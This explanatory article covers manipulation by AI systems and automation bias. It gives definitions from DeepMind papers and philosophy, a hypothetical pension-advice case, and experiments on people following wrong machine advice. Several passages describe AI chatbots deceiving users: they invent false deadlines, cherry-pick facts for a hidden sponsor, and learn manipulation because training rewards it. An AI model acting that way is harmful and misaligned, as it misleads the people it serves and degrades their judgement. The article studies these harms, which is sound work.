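# Manipulation by AI Systems and Misplaced Trust in Computer Output

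## What are manipulation, social engineering and automation bias?

Manipulation by AI systems and misplaced trust in computer output are two ways in which text from a machine can harm the person who reads it. In manipulation, the system, or someone who controls it, moves a person towards a belief or an action by means that weaken the person's judgement. Misplaced trust can occur without manipulation, when people accept wrong or slanted output because a computer produced it. Research on manipulation comes mostly from philosophy, psychology and law. Research on misplaced trust developed around aircraft cockpits, where pilots had to decide how far to believe automated alerts. Large language models, which are programs trained on text to produce text, have brought the two subjects together, since a person may argue with a model and look up facts in it in the same conversation. A chatbot is a language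 model that people converse with, and an agent is one that also acts through software tools, for example by sending emails or making payments.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Much of the current vocabulary comes from Google DeepMind. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion uses incentives that nobody could resist, such as a threat of violence. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way that the target could, at least in theory, resist.

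*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) built on that scheme to test whether a Google model could change people's beliefs and choices. It defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion has open goals and supplies relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, so it succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the target's ability to reason by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief.

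Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from coercion and nudging. Coercion forcibly narrows a person's options, while nudging changes how the options are arranged, as when a cafeteria manager puts the healthier food at eye level. The boundary between nudging and manipulation is less clear than it looks. A surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate but not the 10% fatality rate has said nothing untrue, yet more patients will probably agree to the operation. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms turn a nudge into manipulation.

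Manipulation can also use only true statements. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of someone who wants to stop you from flying and tells you about real, recent plane crashes. Checking each statement in a chatbot's answer therefore cannot settle whether the answer is manipulative. Real conversations usually mix manipulation with legitimate persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

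The Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and "manipulation" for deceiving them. "Manipulative persuasion" is therefore a contradiction in his usage, whereas DeepMind treats it as one of two kinds of persuasion. DeepMind's broader usage suits the experimental evidence better, because an experiment that records a change of mind often cannot show which kind of influence caused it. But readers may then take a finding that chatbots are persuasive to mean that they are manipulative, which the finding alone does not support.

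Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia groups most of the candidates into three kinds of account, on which manipulation bypasses reason, is a form of trickery, or is pressure short of coercion. A popular version of the first holds that secrecy distinguishes manipulation from other influence. Carroll and colleagues lean toward this view, arguing that a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone is a difficult case for them. Everyone can see what the teenager is doing and why, and most people would call it manipulative, but nobody would call it coercion. DeepMind's definition avoids this difficulty because it is based on damage to reasoning and does not require secrecy. A hard case for that definition is the gruesome picture on a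 cigarette packet, which appeals to fear and teaches a smoker nothing new, but does not obviously manipulate anyone.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm lies in the manipulation itself, which fails to respect the target's ability to deliberate, and it occurs even when the attempt doesn't work. Outcome harm occurs only when the manipulation changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests. A similar distinction applies to measurement. A model's propensity is how often it uses manipulative tactics, and its efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change.

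Rational persuasion involves no process harm in this scheme, but it can still lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who follows good advice and gives a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Manipulation can also have good results. A friend who uses a guilt trip to stop a woman from returning to an abusive partner may do her a great deal of good, though an honest way would still have been better.

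Some philosophers do not accept that manipulation is harmful in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, Shlomo Cohen holds that it is not even typically bad, because much everyday tact consists of managing other people's feelings by non-rational means. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, so any wrong done to them has little to do with autonomy. These objections have some force when applied to flattery at a dinner party, but much less when applied to manipulation by an adviser whom someone consults to find out what is true.

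Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues describe it, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A developer testing a model before release cannot wait to see whether harm occurs, and is not allowed to inflict real losses on volunteers to find out. This is one reason why these researchers count manipulative tactics as well as their effects.

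### Social engineering

Social engineering is manipulation to get information, money or access. NIST's *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines it as an attempt to trick someone into revealing information, such as a password, that an attacker can use against a system or network. The Council of the EU's *Social engineering* adds actions that compromise the victim's security, and says that attackers usually pose as a trusted person or source. A burglar who dresses as a gas engineer to get into a house uses the same method. Social engineering relies on psychology more than on technical skill.

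Nearly all social engineering involves deception, because the attacker uses someone else's credibility. The definition does not depend on the tool, so it also covers attacks in which an AI system writes the message, imitates the voice or holds the conversation.

### Automation bias, trust and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output and to discount information that contradicts it, even when that information is correct. It produces two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by acting on wrong automated advice, for example by changing a correctly spelled name because a spell-checker marked it as wrong. An error of omission occurs when a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, such as a misspelling that the spell-checker passed over. Errors of omission are easy to overlook in discussions of chatbots because the chatbot's output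 contains no wrong sentence to point to.

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, though people often use the words interchangeably. El-Sayed and colleagues adopt a definition of trust as "willingness to depend" on another party despite possible bad consequences. A doctor may distrust a diagnostic program but follow it anyway because the waiting room is full, while a colleague who trusts the same program may check every result out of habit. Asking people how much they trust a system is thus a poor substitute for observing how they use its advice.

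One common measure of what they do is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone thinks she should save 300 a month, a chatbot recommends 500, and she settles on 450, she has moved 150 of the 200 between her estimate and the advice. The weight she gave the advice is therefore 150 ÷ 200, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. A high weight isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice may be better than her guess. Over-reliance means following automated advice when it is wrong, so an experimenter needs to know the right answer to detect it.

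### Where the harm comes from

This kind of harm has four possible sources. A malicious user can use an AI system to harm other people. The operator, the company that runs the system and offers it to the public, can have an interest that it hides from the public. The system can behave manipulatively without being asked to. Its output can also be unintentionally wrong. It is important to distinguish these sources because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, banning fraudsters from a service does not make its answers correct.

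Carroll and colleagues describe two ways an AI model could learn to manipulate people without its designers intending it. First, it could imitate the human manipulation that is common in the novels and internet text used to train it. Second, developers commonly train a system to score well on some human response, such as clicks, viewing time or the approval of people who rate its answers, and manipulation may raise the score. For example, a video service that maximises viewing time could do well by drawing people into a long series, since many will keep watching merely because they have already watched hours of it. Such an incentive does not guarantee manipulation, because the system may never discover the tactic or may lack the data or capacity to use it.

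The DeepMind papers differ slightly on whether a program can manipulate without intent. Akbulut and colleagues write of "deliberately" circumventing a person's reasoning, whereas El-Sayed and colleagues' formal definition of a manipulative output requires only that the output exploit biases or misrepresent information in ways likely to degrade a decision. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that a lawyer could attribute intention to the designers, the product or the user, and suggests foreseeable effect as an alternative, much as in negligence law. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a related option, that an algorithm manipulates when its designer did not take enough care to prevent it from doing so. This last option seems the most useful for sorting out harms, because it requires no theory of machine minds and keeps responsibility with people who could have prevented the harm.

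### One pension, four sources

A 55-year-old woman has an old workplace pension that will pay her a guaranteed income for life. She asks a chatbot what to do with it, and the chatbot advises her to move the money into an investment fund.

Suppose first that the reasons are sound. She is seriously ill and wants to leave something to her children, and the old pension would end at her death. The chatbot explains the fund's charges and risks and the guarantee she would give up. This is rational persuasion. Even if the fund collapses the following year and she suffers an outcome harm, nobody has manipulated her.

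Now suppose the chatbot falsely tells her that transfers close at midnight. This is deception, and false urgency is also one of the eight manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues look for. The same message could have different sources, and she has no way to tell which one is behind it. If a fraudster has set up the chatbot under her pension provider's name to send the money to his account, the source is a malicious user and the case is social engineering. Alternatively, the developers may have rewarded the model in training for every completed transfer, and invented deadlines turned out to produce transfers. In that case, the harm comes from the system's own conduct.

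A hidden sponsor is harder to spot. The operator earns a commission from the fund and has instructed the chatbot to favour it. The chatbot accurately describes the fund's past returns, low charges and early withdrawals, but leaves out the guaranteed income. El-Sayed and colleagues list such cherry-picking as one way of altering a person's choices. Here it is manipulation, because she mistakes a sales pitch for impartial advice and her attention is drawn away from the most important fact. If the fund happens to suit her, there is no outcome harm, but there is still process harm. If the operator had disclosed the commission and the chatbot had mentioned the guarantee, the same recommendation could have counted as honest salesmanship.

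The last case is an honest mistake. No one gains from the transfer, but the chatbot assures her that she can reverse it within a year, which is true of another scheme but not hers. This is not manipulation. It harms her only because she acts on the advice without checking it, which is an error of commission. She could equally have decided on the transfer herself and asked the chatbot to help with the forms. If it did not mention the guarantee, and she assumed from this that all was well, the error would be one of omission.

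The last case may combine a plain error with the system's own conduct. Language models often state false things very confidently, and Carroll and colleagues relay a possible explanation, that people who rate answers during training favor an authoritative tone. If that is right, the mistake about the one-year rule is innocent, but the confident tone that helps persuade the saver is partly a product of what the training rewarded.

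Influence and unexamined trust also strengthen each other. The influence pushes her towards the transfer, and her trust in the chatbot keeps her from making the check that might have stopped it. Ringing her pension scheme would expose the false midnight deadline and the false one-year rule, and the deadline is there partly to keep her from ringing. The influence may also have built up her trust, since politeness, flattery and apparent sympathy can make people readier to accept what a system tells them, whether its arguments are good or bad. A call might well fail to reveal the sponsor, because in that case every fact she read out to the scheme would be correct. She would have to ask what the chatbot had left out and who was paying for it.

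## Do people trust computers more than they should?

Since the 1990s, psychologists and engineers have watched real people do much the same thing as our invented pension saver, who acts on a chatbot's answer without phoning her scheme. One computer scientist worried about this in the 1960s. The experimental results are mixed. In some experiments, people follow a machine even though the instruments in front of them contradict it. In others, they abandon a good statistical model because they have seen it make mistakes, and lose money as a result.

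### ELIZA and the illusion of understanding

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the program ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot* calls it the first program designed explicitly for interaction with humans. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the program's simple workings in the hope that readers would stop being dazzled. ELIZA searched each typed sentence for a keyword and applied a template linked to that keyword. In "It seems that you hate me", a template could pick out "you" and "me", drop everything before "you" and turn the rest into "What makes you think I hate you". If a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA returned a stock remark or reused something from earlier in the conversation.

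Weizenbaum gave the program the role of a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the speaker, who then credits the listener with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability.

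Weizenbaum thought the problem reached well beyond therapy. In his 1966 paper, quoted in *How ELIZA's Success Revealed the Pitfalls of Machine Credibility*, he wrote that anyone who interprets computer output must constantly judge its credibility, and that ELIZA showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding". He was blunter in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, where he wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in *The Therapist That Was Never Alive*).

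Weizenbaum, the programmer who wrote ELIZA, observed that people credit a machine with understanding it lacks. He did not count how many users did this, and he did not ask anyone to act on what ELIZA typed. Psychologists took another three decades to properly test whether people also do what a machine tells them.

### Students and pilots with an imperfect aid

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known test in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, describes the design. Eighty students sat at a desktop flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and they watched a map and a set of gauges. They pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

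Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka told them that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid gave no alert for six events, and for six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students without an aid dealt with the same events by watching their instruments.

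| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 with no alert | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The top row is the best evidence in the literature for errors of omission, because both groups faced identical events and only one had a computer aid to rely on. The 65% rate for errors of commission has no comparison group, since people without an aid receive no instructions to follow. It is still surprisingly high, given that the correct answer was on the same screen and the students knew which source to believe. Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, while 23% followed all of them.

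Just as important, the bottom row shows that students with the aid did better overall, because its prompts were correct on the other 88 events. The aid prevented many small slips but produced a cluster of failures where it was wrong. The higher total score counts against concluding from this experiment that people should work without such aids.

Judging by their estimates, the students trusted the aid somewhat less than it deserved. They guessed, on average, that it gave notice of 81% of events, when it actually gave notice of 94%. They still followed two out of three wrong instructions.

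Students working for course credit have little at stake, but researchers have also tested airline pilots. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded the pilots of five signs, besides the alert, of a real engine fire, then had the alerting system announce a fire that did not exist. Virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

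Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that when pilots of highly automated cockpits described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. A pilot can thus follow an alert without checking it and later believe that he checked.

### A robot guide in a staged fire

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech, found that people followed a robot's directions during a mock fire even after it had proved unreliable, and even when the experimenters had told some of them that it had broken down. The 42 volunteers, mostly college students, had first followed the brightly coloured robot to a conference room to complete a survey. According to TechRadar's *In an emergency, humans are too trusting of robots*, the researchers had set out to learn whether people would trust a robot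 at all.

The researchers found that people stopped following the robot only when it made errors during the emergency itself. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* adds that some volunteers kept following it even then, in some cases towards a darkened room blocked by furniture.

The researchers offered several less alarming explanations. The volunteers may have known there was no real danger, followed out of politeness, or supposed that the experiment required it. These objections are serious because a person who believes a fire is fake risks nothing by going the wrong way. With 42 people spread over several versions of the set-up, the study is better evidence that such behaviour occurs than of how common it is.

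### How far people move towards advice

Numerical estimates allow a finer measure of reliance than a button press or a turn down a corridor, which is all or nothing. This measure, the weight of advice, is how far people move from their first guess toward the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, is advised 140 and settles on 120 has moved half of the way, a weight of 0.5. That is also roughly the right weight for advice from one other person of similar ability, because the average of two independent guesses tends to be more accurate than either. People usually move only 30–35% of the way, so they tend to give human advice too little weight.

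Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used this measure to test whether the label on advice changes how far people move toward it. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a man in a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. One group read that an algorithm had calculated the figure from earlier participants' estimates, and the other read that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm simply averaged the estimates. The mean weight of advice was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. For forecasts of pop-chart positions, the figures were 0.37 and 0.21. Even when people predicted how attractive and funny a stranger would find a potential date, the mean was higher under the algorithm label, at 0.38 compared with 0.26.

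Logg and her colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the dating result. On average the researchers expected the opposite, with the human label ahead by 0.14.

This does not show that people trust algorithms too much, because preferring machines to people is different from over-reliance, which requires the machine to be wrong. The advice in the photograph experiment was the average of 415 guesses and missed the true weight by one pound. If all the guessers' errors are independent and equally large, the best weight to give the average of *n* other people's guesses is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1), which for 415 people is more than 0.99. Real errors are never fully independent, and the participants could not know how good the figure was, so nobody should hold them to that standard. Still, the weight of 0.45 they gave it was too low, and the algorithm label made them more accurate by leading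 them to adjust their guesses more toward the advice.

### Giving up on an algorithm that errs

The researchers' wrong prediction came from a reputable paper, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, participants acted as admissions officers and used data such as test scores and interview quality to forecast how well business-school applicants had later done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results, some saw the model's forecasts with the true results, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether a bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants.

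The model was far from perfect, but its forecasts in the practice round were off by 23 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants' forecasts. Yet people who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the five experiments, people who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83% of them had seen it beat the human. In the first experiment, the participants' own forecasts earned an average of $1.38, 40 cents less than the $1.78 the model would have earned.

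The same pattern appeared when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task in which the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model. It also appeared when people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's rather than their own, so vanity alone cannot explain it. Seeing a human make larger mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to choose the human.

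People's prior expectations seem to be part of the explanation. Control participants in the largest experiment expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed six. They also overestimated the human forecasters, expecting about 17 correct placements when the actual number was two, yet disappointment with the humans did not have the same effect.

This aversion also does harm outside the laboratory. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to these experiments, cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer forecasting errors. The paper's main finding is that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly.

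### What reconciles the findings

The two groups of researchers disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in Dietvorst's control groups, who had not seen the model perform, chose it more often than they chose the human. People start out trusting the machine, perhaps far too much, and trust it less once they see its errors. Participants in the photograph experiment did not learn the man's true weight before guessing again, so they never saw any errors.

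How strongly people prefer an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When Logg and her colleagues reused the airline-passenger task with 403 new participants, the preference for the algorithm was weaker among those choosing between it and their own estimate than among those choosing between it and a stranger's. Experienced professionals who make forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. People who think they are good at a task, rightly or wrongly, have more reason to rely on their own judgment instead of an algorithm.

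Trust also depends on the kind of task. Logg and her colleagues cite earlier studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to an algorithm's, and in which imagined patients followed a doctor more readily than a computer. The dating experiment was also about taste, so people don't simply want machines for facts and humans for matters of taste. But its participants were predicting someone else's taste, which is a question with a right answer. Difficulty probably matters too. Input's *Researchers have found people trust algorithms over humans* describes an experiment in which 1,500 people judged whether a human's or an algorithm's count of a crowd was more likely to be correct. They favoured the algorithm more as the crowds grew.

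None of this fully explains the results from the cockpit and the robot. The students at the flight simulator could have seen every one of the aid's errors, but only by checking the gauges during a joystick task that never let up, and nothing on the screen marked an instruction as wrong. Dietvorst's participants received the true answer after each practice forecast and had nothing else to do but compare. Whether people notice an error therefore seems to depend on someone putting the right answer next to the wrong one. The robot's earlier failure was just as easy to notice, and people followed it anyway. This suggests that for a past error to make people cautious, it must also bear on the decision at hand, and they need time to think of it. On this evidence, relying on experience alone to teach caution would be a mistake, because people may learn it in a calm comparison and still not apply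 it under pressure.

### Why people lean on machines

In Aviation Today's account of the 1999 study, Skitka's preferred explanation is that people rely on the aid to save effort. Monitoring instruments is tedious, the aid is usually right, and most people choose whatever takes the least thought. This is plausible, but her data only partly support it. Students with the aid rated the experiment just as difficult and reported just as much effort as students without it, and they were no better at the joystick task of keeping a target centred. If the aid saved them effort, they did not notice it or put it into that task.

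A second explanation is that people regard the computer as an authority, more consistent and less biased than they are. The participants in Dietvorst's experiments held something like this view. They rated the model better than human forecasters at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but rated humans better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They were largely right about consistency, which is one reason simple formulas often beat experts. But it is a mistake to take "consistent" to mean "correct", because a formula that leaves out a relevant factor will leave it out every time.

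Limited attention differs from either of these because it can lead a person to follow a wrong instruction whatever they think of computers. The person may not have looked at the gauge, may have looked without taking in what it showed, or may have read it correctly and believed the computer instead. An observer would see the same button press in all three cases. Only in the last has the person judged the computer more believable than the gauge, and in the other two they might sincerely deny trusting the machine.

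Finally, people may feel less responsible for a task when they share it with a computer. People clap and cheer less loudly in a group than alone, and Skitka suggests they treat a computer as another member of the group. In her experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66, and missed more events it did not announce, with a correlation of 0.44. The association is strong by the standards of psychology, but it comes from 39 students who answered the questions after the task, so it cannot establish whether the attitude or the errors came first.

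In her second experiment, she compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot shared the duty to monitor. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. They should have done worse if people simply feel less responsible when they share a duty, and better if having a second person to monitor helps. Possibly the two effects cancelled out.

Mosier and her colleagues found that imposing external accountability on the airline pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they dealt with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But feeling accountable may not have caused them to check more, since a conscientious pilot may be inclined to do both.

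### What people say and what they do

Surveys suggest that the public is cautious about trusting AI. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Overall, 54% were wary about trusting AI systems. In advanced economies 39% trusted them, compared with 57% in emerging economies. These answers are nearly two years old, so the proportions may have changed.

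Yet two-thirds of respondents used AI regularly. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66% of employees reported relying on AI output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

The 54% who are wary of AI and the 66% who have relied on unchecked output come from different groups, so the two figures aren't enough to conclude that people rely on what they distrust. People who use AI at work may be more trusting than others, although Gillespie and colleagues report that employees' trust in AI at work was similar to the public's. If both figures applied to the same group, at least 20% of its members must have relied on unchecked output despite being wary, because the two shares add up to 120%. The real overlap could be much larger.

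The 66% is a rough figure in other ways. Someone who once pasted in a paragraph unread and someone who never checks anything could both have said yes. But people also tend to under-report habits that make them look careless, and the pilots' memories of cues that were never there suggest that some people who say they check are mistaken. In Skitka's experiments, the researchers knew the right answers and could count the errors, which is not possible with a questionnaire. The questionnaire should therefore carry less weight than the behavioural studies on how often people follow wrong output, and more on what they think of AI.

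The respondents' answers may be consistent. Gillespie and her colleagues found people more sceptical about the safety, security and social impact of AI than about its technical ability to give useful output. A worker can believe that AI is bad for privacy and jobs and still expect it to summarise a contract correctly. Those concerns give her no particular reason to read the contract herself.

The public's trust in computers is therefore "implicit" in a fairly literal sense. People don't profess it, and many would deny it, but they show it by what they leave unchecked. This trust is conditional, since Dietvorst's participants withdrew it as soon as they saw the model's errors. But most computer output arrives without the correct answer beside it, and some arrives with no sign that a computer produced it. Over half of the employees in the survey avoided revealing when they had used AI and presented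 its output as their own. A manager who reads a memo produced this way may be relying on a chatbot she would say she doesn't trust.

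## How often do people follow a chatbot that is wrong?

Unlike flight-deck aids and forecasting models, which give people an alert or a number, a chatbot answers almost any question in ordinary sentences, usually with reasons. Shaw and Nave, two researchers at the Wharton School, ran the most direct test of what people do when such an answer is wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) reports their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total. The paper is a preprint, but they registered their hypotheses in advance.

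### A chatbot with hidden instructions

Participants answered seven questions to which people often give a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Some participants worked alone, while others had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the same screen. They could ask it anything or ignore it, and they typed in their own answers. Instructions hidden from participants made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random and about equally often, with a short explanation each time.

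In Study 1, 121 people worked alone in a laboratory and got 45.8% of the questions right. Another 238 could consult the chatbot, and they got 71.0% right on questions where its answer was correct and 31.5% where it was wrong. These percentages include the nearly half of questions on which participants never opened the chat. When they did consult it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

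The 79.8% doesn't measure how often the chatbot led people astray, because many would have given the same wrong answer anyway. Those working alone got more than half the questions wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure of the harm. Participants could choose whether to consult the chatbot, and did so on only 52.8% of these questions. If having it available made no difference to the rest, accuracy fell by roughly 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528) on the questions they did ask about, or about one right answer lost for every four consultations.

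Having the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers. Their average confidence was 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which held even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate.

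Reports of these experiments sometimes say that people followed wrong advice 80% of the time and sometimes 73%. The paper gives both figures, 80% for Study 1 alone and 73.2% for all the experiments pooled. The pool includes a group that received bonuses and immediate feedback and followed wrong advice only 57.9% of the time. The groups without special conditions are the closest match to someone at home with no bonus or feedback. They followed wrong advice 80% of the time in Study 1, 75% in Study 2 and 80% in Study 3.

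Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender". Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2), and Shaw and Nave propose AI as a System 3 that can replace either. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes System 3 as equal to the other two in its influence on today's decision making. The experiments cannot establish this, because they recorded what people typed but not how they arrived at it. Participants who thought over the explanation and found it convincing are counted as having surrendered, along with those who copied the answer without reading the explanation. "Over-reliance" is a safer term, because it refers only to what people did.

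### Time pressure, bonuses and feedback

In Study 2, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. The time limit made little difference to how often people followed wrong advice, which was 72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without. But among people who rejected the advice, those with the limit were less likely to find the right answer themselves. On the one question each participant faced without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%.

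Time pressure also made an accurate chatbot more valuable. Under the limit, participants who consulted it at least twice got 71.3% right when its answers were correct and 12.1% right when they were wrong. People with unlimited time and no chatbot got 46.9% right. The first group chose to use the chatbot repeatedly, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the results suggest that people in a hurry have the most to gain from a chatbot and are the least able to recover from its mistakes.

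Study 3 tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they had become better at telling good answers from bad, not just more suspicious. Even so, they answered only 45.5% of questions correctly when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% without it.

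Since the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate their effects. The feedback may explain the result, because bonuses had no consistent effect in a much larger experiment on a different task, checking AI suggestions, and Dietvorst's participants lost faith in a model after seeing its forecasts next to the true results. Immediate feedback is rare outside a laboratory. Someone who moves her pension on a chatbot's advice may not learn for twenty years whether the advice was good.

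### How reliable does a chatbot need to be?

It does not follow that people should avoid chatbots that make mistakes. Let *p* be the share of questions the chatbot gets right. Using the rounded results of Study 1, having it available makes no difference on average when

0.71*p* + 0.31(1 − *p*) = 0.46

This gives 0.40*p* = 0.15, so *p* is about 0.38. People in this experiment would have done better with the chatbot than without it as long as it was right more than about 38% of the time. With unrounded figures, the break-even point is 36%. The same calculation for Study 3 gives quite different results for its two groups.

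| | Right without chatbot | Right when advice was correct | Right when advice was wrong | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, control group | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The group with bonuses and feedback was better at rejecting wrong advice, but it still needed a more reliable chatbot to benefit from the advice, because its members also did much better on their own. A specialist who is right 95% of the time without help would need a very reliable chatbot to benefit.

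The calculation assumes that people would consult the chatbot and follow it as often as they did in the experiment, where about half its answers were wrong. Someone used to a chatbot that is nearly always right may follow it more readily, which would increase both the benefit from its good answers and the harm from its bad ones. A more important assumption is that every mistake does equal harm.

On the Study 1 figures, people with access to a chatbot that is right 95% of the time would get about 69% of questions right, compared with 46% alone. Access raises accuracy by about 25 percentage points on questions the chatbot gets right and lowers it by about 14 on questions it gets wrong. Weighted by how often each happens, that is a gain of 23.9 points and a loss of 0.7, so the gain is about 33 times the loss. If the questions the chatbot gets wrong matter more than 33 times as much as the others,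 access does more harm than good.

Someone who controls a chatbot can choose which questions it answers wrongly, whereas honest mistakes would fall on the most damaging questions only by very bad luck. A woman could get a hundred good answers about recipes and train times, then ask about her pension. Her trust would be reasonable given the chatbot's record, but a fund that secretly pays the operator needs only that one answer to be slanted. Relying on a chatbot can therefore be sensible on average and still leave people open to manipulation by whoever controls it.

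People who have come to trust a system may do much worse when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The system was simulated, so the figures do not show how often this happens in hospitals.

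### Do professionals do better?

Experts doing familiar work may be less likely to follow a chatbot that is wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many experiments showing automation bias had used online workers with no stake in the task and no knowledge of it, such as people guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker in three experiments where experts did tasks from their own work. Four other studies, all of which used experts on suitable tasks, found none. Results from people paid a small amount to do puzzles may therefore not predict how a doctor would act when treating a patient.

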